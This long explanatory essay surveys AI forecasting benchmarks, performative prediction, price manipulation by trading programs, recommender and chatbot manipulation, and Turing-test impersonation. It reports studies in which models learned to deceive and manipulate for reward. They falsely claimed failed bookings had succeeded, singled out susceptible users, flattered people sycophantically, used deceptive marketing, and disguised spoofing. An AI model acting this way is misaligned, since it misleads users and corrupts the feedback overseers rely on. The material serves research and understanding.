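Predicting 5 for everyone is more accurate, but it's useless to a manager who wants to know who would mind returning to the office. She could find out from the predictions that are always a point too low. It also matters how researchers calculate a correlation. If all five colleagues like working from home and dislike queueing, predicting 5 for the first question and 2 for the second will match the pattern of each person's answers, even though the predictions use no information about that person. The interview study calculated its correlations across questions in this way, and Peng and colleagues point out that its figure was much higher than theirs.

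*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared language models with a simple baseline, which predicts that each person will give the average answer of the other participants. The baseline was more accurate in all four data sets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. It had an unfair advantage, since nobody knows the average answer to a new question before asking people. But a model that predicted individual differences well should still have been more accurate.

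Ahn and colleagues estimated how much of the variation around the average answer could be predicted, using questions that the same people had answered twice, usually about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation was stable, but the model's predictions accounted for only about 5% of the variation. Most of what the model missed was specific to the question. For example, a person who is careful with money may still drive too fast, so a general description of her as cautious would lead to the wrong prediction about her driving. A standard statistical method that could also learn from other participants' answers accounted for 15% using the same personal records, so the records contained useful information that the model had not extracted.

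The model did much better when the questions asked whether people supported particular policies, probably because political views are more closely correlated than most tastes are. In the data from Peng and colleagues, the newer models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro predicted individual differences less well than GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning on people's earlier answers made the spread of predictions more realistic but made the predictions worse at distinguishing one person from another.

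Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave people's Facebook posts to four older models and had the models fill in a personality test as each person would. The posts did not consistently improve the answers, and the models often placed people with extreme personalities near the middle.

On this evidence, a model given someone's file can usually predict little about how that person differs from others of the same age, sex and politics. A conversation gives the model more information, because it can ask questions and adjust to the replies, but none of these studies tested this.

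### How to score a forecast

Researchers usually score forecasts of events with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts, and lower is better. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the central bank will raise interest rates, she scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it does and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. The score for a set of forecasts is the average. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is 70%, she can expect a score of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

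A forecaster can get a low score without skill. If 30% of events happen, someone who answers 30% every time scores 0.21 without reading the questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) compared six models with this kind of constant forecast on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The models saw only the question and could not search for news. On events from July 2025 onwards, the constant forecast scored 0.216 and four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. A small model from the Chinese company Alibaba did worse than the constant forecast.

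Li and colleagues treat all these events as later than the models' training data, but their list of dates confirms this for only one of the Claude models, Opus 4.1. That model had the best score, 0.183, so any outcomes in the other models' training data did not help them much. On 64 political questions, not all about elections, Opus 4.1 scored 0.179, close to its overall average. Information retained from training evidently gives a model only a small advantage in forecasting, and the systems that do well also use current news.

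### AI against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have repeatedly predicted events more accurately than the crowd. Each round has 500 questions, half about data series such as economic statistics and share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents for a contract that pays one dollar implies a probability of about 36%.

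In autumn 2025, the best language model trailed the superforecasters by 0.017 Brier points, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, which projected that models would catch up in November 2026. In July 2026, four months before the projected date, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, although chance could easily explain the difference.

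Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from July 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving. The superforecasters had also answered once and largely alone, whereas they normally discuss questions and update their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for the difference in questions but acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

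More recent contests suggest that the humans' old forecasts were not the main reason for the result. The forecasting platform Metaculus gives the same questions to ten of its best forecasters and a large number of AI bots, and hides the humans' answers from the bots. It then compares the human team with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better. The bot team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026, and −0.26 in summer 2026, the last according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The last two differences are too small to show that the humans were better, but four of the ten humans still beat every bot in the summer contest.

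In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) abandons his view of a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he is not neutral, but his explanation is plausible. He still thinks people generally have better judgement, but says an AI system makes up for this by doing research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, the company's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board.

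### Do AI forecasters know more than the market?

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their answers are due, so a system can do well by repeating that price. Good Judgment notes that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares the scores of models that ForecastBench runs both with and without the price. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by copying the price exactly.

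Dominus then compared 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, with the market price, and 442 did significantly worse. None reliably beat the market once Dominus adjusted for the number of tests, because a few of the 527 will look skilled by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each would have counted as beating the market if it had been the only one tested. AI systems may therefore have caught up with superforecasters, but neither group has shown that it can reliably beat the market.

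The test was stricter than Dominus's summary suggests. It compares forecasts with the market price on the day they were due, although Dominus describes a comparison with the price forecasters were shown, which was ten days older and less accurate. ForecastBench's organisers defend using the later price by saying that the competing systems can look up current information. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 69 beat the earlier price, though some were probably lucky. Dominus also cautions that a forecast close to the market price may not have been copied from it, since a good forecaster who reads the same news will often reach the same number.

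*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, tested by the investment firm Bridgewater, in which several AI agents search the news separately and each make a forecast. A supervising agent looks for disagreements between them and runs further searches to resolve these. A formula then moves the combined forecast away from 50%, because language models tend to hedge, for example by giving 60% when the evidence supports 85%. On ForecastBench's market questions, the system scored 0.085 and the market price 0.096 (lower is better). Prediction-market sites were blocked, so copying prices can't explain this result. When the researchers supplied the price as well, the system's score improved to 0.075.

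However, these events had already happened, so a search engine can leak the answer. Alur and colleagues give the example of asking whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December 2024. A system meant to use only information available up to July might search for "Google stock price analysis" and find an article that mentions the outcome. They estimate that about 1.65% of search results leaked this kind of information.

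The AIA Forecaster was also tested on a harder set of questions, taken from busy markets on politics, economics and technology. It did worse than the market, scoring 0.126 against 0.111 (lower is better), but combining its forecasts with the market's produced a better score than the market's alone. A less accurate forecaster can help in this way if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two events both happen. A market that gave them 50% and 90% scores 0.13, and a model that gave them 90% and 40% scores 0.185. The averages of their forecasts, 70% and 65%, score 0.106, which is better than either. So the AIA Forecaster had found information that traders had missed or underused, even though the traders knew more overall.

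The Financial Times found less evidence that AI has independent knowledge in a test on US interest rate decisions. According to Good Judgment's summary, an AI system did as well as the market but relied heavily on market-based estimates. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters were certain of a rate cut, while the market put the chance in the low 90s and the AI system sometimes put it below 90%. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but one correct forecast of such a likely event is weak evidence of skill.

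### Share prices

Shares are harder to predict profitably than most events, because their prices already reflect what many traders have read and concluded. In an influential 2023 study, the economists Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang asked ChatGPT whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's shares, and found that its answers helped predict the next day's returns. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested early models and traders have since had years to use the same method.

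Tests on past share prices are also unreliable if the model learned the outcomes in training. Li and colleagues cite research showing that instructing a model to ignore later events does not make it forecast like a model that never learned about them. Their own test included only 14 financial questions on events from July 2025 onwards, far too few to support a conclusion.

Half of ForecastBench consists of data questions, some of which are about future share prices. By July 2026, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard for this half, but its questions also cover subjects such as armed conflict and economic statistics. An AI that estimates the chance of a share rising better than superforecasters do also may not make money by trading it. Alur and colleagues point out that a real trader pays transaction costs, which comparisons with market prices usually ignore.

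Some companies say they are already making money from AI forecasts. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), one start-up's founder says its AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and another claims to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the Kalshi result, since someone making fair bets would have at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of multiplying their money that much. But founders with bad results have little reason to talk about them, and a strategy that works with small sums on a prediction market may fail with the much larger sums that professional investors trade. Success can also be temporary, because markets may become harder to predict once many traders have access to good AI forecasters, as Alur and colleagues note.

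## How a system built to predict or please can come to steer people

Some forecasts affect the events they predict. For example, a widely read forecast that a bank will fail can help make it fail. Scores such as the Brier score don't account for this effect, so a forecaster can improve its score by changing events as well as by understanding them. Similarly, when developers reward a system for pleasing people, it can get better reactions by changing what those people want or believe. In both cases, manipulation can arise without anyone asking for it.

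### Forecasts that change events

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Abram Demski published a short story, "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", about a machine trained only to make accurate forecasts. People act on its forecasts, so if it forecasts that shares will rise, they rise. Several different forecasts might come true in this way, and the training does not favour one that is good for people.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a mathematical theory of performative predictions, which change the probability of the events they predict. In their example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges her a high interest rate, which makes it harder for her to repay. Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale similarly accused credit scores of "creating the financial distress they claim merely to indicate", in a passage quoted in *Self-fulfilling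 Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked what a forecaster would do under these conditions if it cared only about its score. One of their examples is a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, in which so many customers withdraw their money at once that the bank may collapse. Readers are more likely to withdraw when the forecast is high. In a simple version, publishing the forecast p leads to a run with probability

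f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

If the published forecast of a run is p, the chance of a run is 0.3 + 0.5p. A forecast of 0 leads to a 30% chance, and a forecast of 1 to an 80% chance. An honest forecast has to equal the probability that results from publishing it. Solving p = 0.3 + 0.5p gives p = 0.6.

With the Brier score, the system loses (1 − p)² if there is a run and p² if there isn't. Its expected loss is

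f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p²

= f(p)(1 − 2p) + p²

= (0.3 + 0.5p)(1 − 2p) + p²

= 0.3 − 0.1p

The loss falls steadily as the forecast rises, so the system gets its best score by announcing that a run is certain. Splitting the expected loss into two parts shows where the gain comes from. One part, f(1 − f), is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true probability, and the other, (p − f)², is the penalty for misstating that probability.

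| Forecast | Chance of a run | Remaining uncertainty | Penalty for misstatement | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 (honest) | 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 70% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Exaggerating adds 0.04 to the system's penalty but makes the outcome easier to predict, which takes off 0.08. The score rewards predictable outcomes, whether good or bad. If the response were f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the honest forecast would be 0.4 and the best-scoring one would be 0, which would calm customers and cut the chance of a run from 40% to 20%.

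Few forecasts have this much influence. If the true probability given a forecast p were f(p) = 0.48 + 0.2p, the honest forecast would still be 60%, but the best-scoring one would be about 63%, which would make the true probability 61%. Most readers could accept an error of that size.

Changing the scoring formula doesn't solve the problem in general. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if only an honest forecast earns the best expected score when the forecast cannot affect the event. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that under every such rule, a dishonest forecast can earn the best expected score when the forecast does affect the event. Under fairly mild assumptions about how events respond to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it assigns some outcome a probability of zero. In their simulations, errors of more than 5% to 10% were common.

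Honesty isn't always enough either. In the original version of the bank example, the response to the forecast is a curve, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be honest. The expected Brier loss is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so the system scores equally well whether the bank will probably survive or probably collapse.

### When every forecast is wrong

Sometimes no forecast can be accurate, because people act on it and change the outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the system predicts 90%, they receive the care and most survive, so the prediction looks far too high. After retraining on these results, the system predicts 20%, so the patients lose the extra care and most die. Further retraining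 would keep switching the prediction between 90% and 20%.

A system that found the best-scoring prediction would be worse for the patients. It would predict exactly 70%, the highest figure that doesn't trigger extra care, and 90% of them would die. Its expected Brier loss would be 0.13, compared with 0.65 if it predicted 90% and the extra care saved most of them.

In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, the philosopher Amanda Askell describes a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99% accuracy, as long as they don't see the prediction. Bob, a rebel, deliberately defeats it. If it shows him a probability of 50% or more that he will do something, he doesn't do it, and if the probability is lower, he does. The machine can't predict him accurately, even if it has complete information about him and he never acts at random. The best it can do is show him a probability near 50%,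 which earns the same Brier score as a forecast made with no information.

Askell suspects that we need not worry much about this limit, because it arises only where a prediction affects what it predicts. The limit also depends on Bob changing his mind abruptly at 50%. If his likelihood of acting fell gradually as the forecast rose, some forecast would be correct. Oesterheld and colleagues note that an honest forecast always exists if the probability responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

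*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape what happens and whose predictions no efficient test could distinguish from the real outcomes. A forecaster's good record is therefore no evidence that its predictions didn't influence events.

### Would ordinary training produce such a forecaster?

Training may not lead a system to exaggerate, even when exaggerating would score better. Ordinary training calculates how the loss would have changed if the forecast had been slightly different but the outcome had been the same, so it leaves out the forecast's effect on the outcome. Suppose the system in the first bank example forecasts 70%. Runs then happen 65% of the time, so training lowers the forecast. The forecast settles at 60%, where runs also happen 60% of the time, even though a forecast of 100% would have scored better.

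An appendix to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* generalizes this argument and proves that this kind of training settles on an honest forecast if it starts close enough to one and events don't respond too strongly to the forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues had proved a similar result for repeated retraining, and showed that it can otherwise fail to settle, as in the intensive care unit. They call a model "stable" if retraining on the outcomes it produced would leave it unchanged. In the bank example, the stable forecast is 60%, but the one with the best score is 100%.

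A stable forecast can still do harm. In the version with three honest forecasts, a system that started at 50% would drift down to 10%, and one that started at 70% would drift up to 90%. The second system would have no incentive to cause a run, but a run would happen nine times out of ten.

AI safety researchers disagreed about whether the machine in Demski's story would behave as he feared. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) thought that a predictor wouldn't look for self-fulfilling forecasts by default. Its model of the world might include a machine whose forecasts influence people, but it would have no reason to treat that machine as itself. It also couldn't use its own forecast as evidence while still working that forecast out. Maxwell offered $100 for a clear explanation of how such a system could go wrong.

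Lukas Finnveden replied that if training happens while the forecasts affect the world, a system that happened to find self-fulfilling forecasts would score better, and training would select it. He accepted that a system trained only on data it couldn't affect, and then frozen, probably wouldn't behave this way. Demski gave an example in which neither the person nor the machine is trying to steer. Someone often asks the machine what they will do next and tends to follow the answer. This makes them a little more predictable, the machine learns the new pattern, and its forecasts work more and more like suggestions.

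I would side with Maxwell on ordinary training and with Finnveden on many other methods.

 

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and repeats those that earned the most reward. Such a program could learn that forecasting 90% in the first bank example scores better than forecasting 60%, without understanding why. Competition can have the same effect, as Hudson notes of economic pressure in general. If newspapers drop the forecasters with the worst records, those whose alarming forecasts came true will remain.

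David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike tested the effect of selection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They built a simple environment in which a program could get more reward later by giving up some now, although its own objective covered only the immediate reward. When they added an outer process that compared several programs and copied the more successful ones, some programs learned to give up immediate reward. The researchers prevented this by regularly moving the programs between environments, so that they no longer benefited from their own earlier influence.

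Pre-training gives a language model no opportunity to steer people, because the text it predicts already exists. The risk begins when a developer rewards a system for live forecasts that people read and act on.

### Making forecasters compete

One remedy is a better scoring rule. For events with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that can make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired. But these rules reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so a system might learn to forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

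Another remedy is to ask what would happen under each available decision. The intensive care unit could ask for a patient's risk both with and without extra care. The answers then no longer depend on how the doctors react to them, but a dishonest answer can still influence which treatment the doctors choose.

Suppose one treatment works 50% of the time and another 25%, and a doctor picks whichever has the better forecast. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so higher is better. If the predictor reports the true probabilities, the doctor picks the first treatment and the expected score is −0.693. If it instead reports that the first treatment works only 20% of the time, the doctor picks the second, and the expected score rises to −0.562. The predictor scores better by steering the doctor to the worse treatment, because a treatment that fails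 75% of the time has a more predictable outcome than one that fails half the time.

Hudson proposes using at least two predictors and rewarding each only for doing better than the others. If two predictors both give this false forecast, each gets a reward of zero. If one instead gives accurate forecasts, and the doctor goes by the most favourable forecast for each treatment, the doctor picks the first treatment. The accurate forecast then scores −0.693 and the false one −0.916, so the accurate predictor gets a reward of 0.223. A predictor no longer gains by making the outcome more predictable, because that raises both predictors' scores equally. Hudson proves that the doctor ends up with the best treatment whenever neither predictor can gain by changing its forecasts.

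In a small simulation with eight possible actions, this method kept models from learning to steer the decision and reduced steering in models that had already learned it. The proof assumes that all the predictors have access to the true probabilities, which real ones don't. The method also needs a decision-maker, such as a hospital, that chooses from a list of options, so it doesn't work for thousands of bank customers reading the same newspaper.

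### Trading systems that move prices

A trading system can affect the market without publishing a forecast, because its own orders move prices. If its developers reward it only for profit, they also reward it for moving prices to its own advantage.

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) explains how a trader may be able to profit by buying shares and selling them again, purely because of how the trades move the price. This can happen when a trade's effect on the price isn't proportional to its size. Suppose buying 100 shares raises the price by 1p, but selling 400 at once lowers it by only 2p. A system buys four lots of 100, pushing the price from 100p to 104p and paying an average of 102p a share. It then sells all 400 at once, pushing the price down to 102p and receiving an average of 103p. It makes £4 before fees without knowing anything about the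 company.

Another method is spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders with no intention of carrying them out. A large fake order to buy suggests strong demand, so other traders raise their prices, and the spoofer sells to them and cancels the order. According to *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), researchers found in a market simulation that a trading program told only to maximise profit could discover spoofing by itself, as long as it could place and cancel orders. In another simulation, a model learned to disguise its spoofing as ordinary offers to buy and sell.

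*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment by Shearer and colleagues in which a program trained to make a profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, a published figure that contracts use as a reference price. It also cites a 2020 study by Wang and Wellman, who found that spoofers could adapt to evade increasingly good detectors, but their spoofing became less effective as they did. Good detection may therefore limit the damage even when it doesn't catch every spoofer.

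These experiments took place in simulated markets, where a program can practise easily and without legal consequences. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) reported that autonomous AI trading did not yet appear to be in widespread use. But it warned that trading models might learn that they profit from periods of market stress and act to make such periods more likely. Collusion and other manipulation could also emerge without the human manager intending or noticing it, which would be difficult to address under US law because it requires intent.

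A parliamentary committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, which the Bank denied. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is running simulations, including some of herding, in which many traders do the same thing at once. The Bank is also working with other countries' authorities to understand how AI agents might affect trading.

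### Rewarding clicks

Many systems learn from people's reactions, such as clicks on a video or ratings of an answer. A reaction depends both on what the system offers and on the person's tastes, beliefs and mood, so the system can get a better reaction by offering something better or by changing the person.

Suppose a video app recommends ten videos a day. One user likes gardening and clicks on 40% of the gardening videos, so a month of them gets 120 clicks. At first she clicks on only 25% of political rants, but after ten days of rants she has grown angrier and clicks on 60% of them. A month of rants therefore gets 145 clicks, with 25 in the first ten days and 120 in the next twenty.

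Whether the app learns to do this depends on how its training assigns credit. If each recommendation gets credit only for the click that immediately follows, gardening scores higher from the first day. If it also gets credit for clicks later in the month, rants score higher, provided the app shows enough of them for the pattern to emerge. The app can learn this without any concept of anger or politics, simply by repeating the sequences of recommendations that got the most clicks.

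Krueger, Maharaj and Leike also simulated a recommender and found that strong selection between competing versions improved performance partly by changing the users. The simulation included changes in who kept using the service as well as in what they liked. A platform can raise its average click rate by driving away people who are hard to please.

Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed a safeguard in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They trained a model on past behaviour to estimate, before deployment, how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They penalised the recommender when those changes strayed too far from ones they considered safe, such as those that would have happened without its influence. In simulations, the penalised recommender avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced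 engagement.

Choosing that range is a value judgement, because a recommender that introduces someone to opera also changes her tastes. The simulations also can't show how much real platforms change people, as the researchers decided how their simulated users would respond.

### Rewarding approval

Chatbots face a similar incentive in post-training, when developers reward them for highly rated answers. This usually improves the answers. But suppose users who ask about a seriously flawed business plan approve of honest criticism 60% of the time and of praise 75%. Training on their approval will favour praise, even though it is the less informative answer.

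Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined existing data on which answers people preferred, and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. People sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Sycophancy can be manipulative if it exploits a person's wish for reassurance, but a model can also flatter someone without changing anything they believe or do.

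In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on feedback from simulated users in situations such as therapy-style conversations and travel booking. Models learned, for example, to claim that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, because users who believed this gave better ratings.

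In some experiments, only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation. The models learned to recognise these users from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving properly with almost everyone else. Most people disapprove of harmful encouragement, so a model earns the most reward by giving it only to those who will welcome it. An average over all users would hardly reveal the problem.

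The researchers also tried mixing in safety training and using another model to filter out bad answers. These measures helped in some situations but led to subtler manipulation in others. The users were simulated by language models, which may have been easier to exploit than real people, so the 2% figure is weak evidence of how many people are at risk.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the model had also encouraged anger and impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that the changes together had probably weakened the main reward, which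 had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's checks before the release had missed the problem. The new model did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. The trial measured much the same thing as the reward, so it was unlikely to show that the reward was wrong.

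Later research suggests that users' ratings are a poor defence against sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Sycophantic answers made participants more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants rated these answers as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

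Competition for an audience creates similar pressure. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. The audience consisted of language models, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

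*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving method to search 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for cases in which the model might distort a user's view of reality or values, or lead the user to act against those values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common in those about relationships and other personal matters. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for these effects, so a developer who trained a model on those ratings without correction would be rewarding that potential.

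## Passing as human, and what it does to people

The romance-baiting experiment depended on volunteers believing that a language model was a man in Mumbai. Whether a machine can pass for a person is one of the oldest questions about AI, and researchers now have a fairly clear answer for short text exchanges. Its implications are less clear. A program can pass without knowing much about the person it is talking to, and people can become attached to a program that has never pretended to be human.

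### The imitation game

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing described a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead. He proposed replacing the man with a machine to see whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. In the version that is now standard, the interrogator chats with a person and a machine at the same time, and both try to seem human. The machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell which is which.

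This is the three-party version. In the two-party version, the interrogator talks to one witness and decides whether it is human, so the result depends on how trusting interrogators are. If they call 80% of people and 60% of machines human, they misjudge most of the machines but can still partly tell machines from people. In the three-party version, they know that exactly one witness is human, so being trusting doesn't raise the machine's score, and a score of 50% means they are guessing.

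*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the results of 1,023 three-party games of up to five minutes with students and paid online participants. The researchers included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention. The table shows the percentage of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human.

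| Machine | Students | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with a persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without it | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 was given the persona prompt, interrogators chose it over the real person in almost three games out of four. If they had been unable to tell the two apart, they would have chosen it in about half. Students were harder to fool than online participants, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus life, but they still chose GPT-4.5 over their fellow students most of the time.

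### What the prompt did and what judges noticed

A persona prompt tells a model to speak as a particular kind of person. The one in this experiment described a young, rather introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Models without it still had instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with the rules of the game and some recent news. So the 37 points that GPT-4.5 gained came from being told what sort of human to be. Bergen concludes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but are less able to work out what that would take.

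Jones and Bergen chose this prompt because it had done best out of five in a trial, so 73% is closer to a model's best performance than to its usual one. The best performance matters more for judging the risk of deception, since a scammer can also try five prompts and keep the one that works.

Turing expected interrogators to ask about chess, arithmetic and poetry, but only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style, such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation. Questions about human experiences were a poor way to tell humans from models, probably because the training data contains many descriptions of experiences such as being in love. Interrogators did best when they typed something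 bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, although the interrogators who tried these tactics may simply have been more skilful.

A witness's ignorance was also a good sign that it was human. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. The test therefore measures how closely a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person rather than their idea of a machine, which explains how a model can seem more human than people do. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

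### Longer games, another language and speech

Jones and Bergen repeated their five-minute experiment with 15-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa-3.1 56% and ELIZA 17%. People who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were no better at spotting the models.

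Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish to be harder for a model because there is less of it in the training data and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They also had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own persona prompt from the description of the experiment that participants received, rather than writing one themselves. The model passed, with 17 judges right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. Bergen's remark about models needing human guidance may therefore already be out of date, at least when someone thinks to ask the model for a prompt.

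Games in Finland had no time limit and took 30 to 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions each, so the questioning was less thorough than those times suggest. With 33 firm verdicts, the judges' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 67%. The clearest finding is that judges who relied on language were wrong more often than right, typically because they took colloquial Finnish or a missing comma as proof of a human author. Those who looked for signs of a personal life, or tested for known weaknesses of language models, did somewhat better.

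Specialist judges may be harder to fool. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Nobody seems to have run a comparable three-party test with experts in AI or psychology as judges.

In 2025, people could still usually tell voice systems from humans. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) played listeners short recorded conversations between a person and one of nine voice systems. Listeners took the systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real English speakers and 70% for real Chinese speakers. The systems said sensible things, but their rhythm was too regular and they rarely hesitated or breathed. Familiarity with AI helped, with the most experienced listeners right 79% of the time and the least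 experienced 64%. The study stopped collecting judgements in September 2025, and newer voice systems may well do better.

Models can also fake a group discussion. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants tried to tell real social media discussions from generated ones. They found discussions by Llama 3 70B harder to recognise as generated than those by GPT-4o, and the length of a discussion made no significant difference.

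### Imitating someone you know

These tests all measure whether a model can pass as a human. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can pass as one particular man in front of his friends. In its Personal Imitation Game, an interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two players. One is supposed to be a person the interrogator knows, and the other is an impersonator. They discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules forbid giveaway questions like what someone got for their birthday.

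The game is hard even without AI. In ten groups of three people who knew each other well, interrogators identified the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, a result that chance could explain.

Wellyanto then built a system to impersonate himself, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. It had an archive of 434,085 messages from ten years of his conversations, the results of a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Before each reply, the system retrieved the 50 passages from the archive most similar to the current chat. Twenty of his friends took part without knowing that AI was involved.

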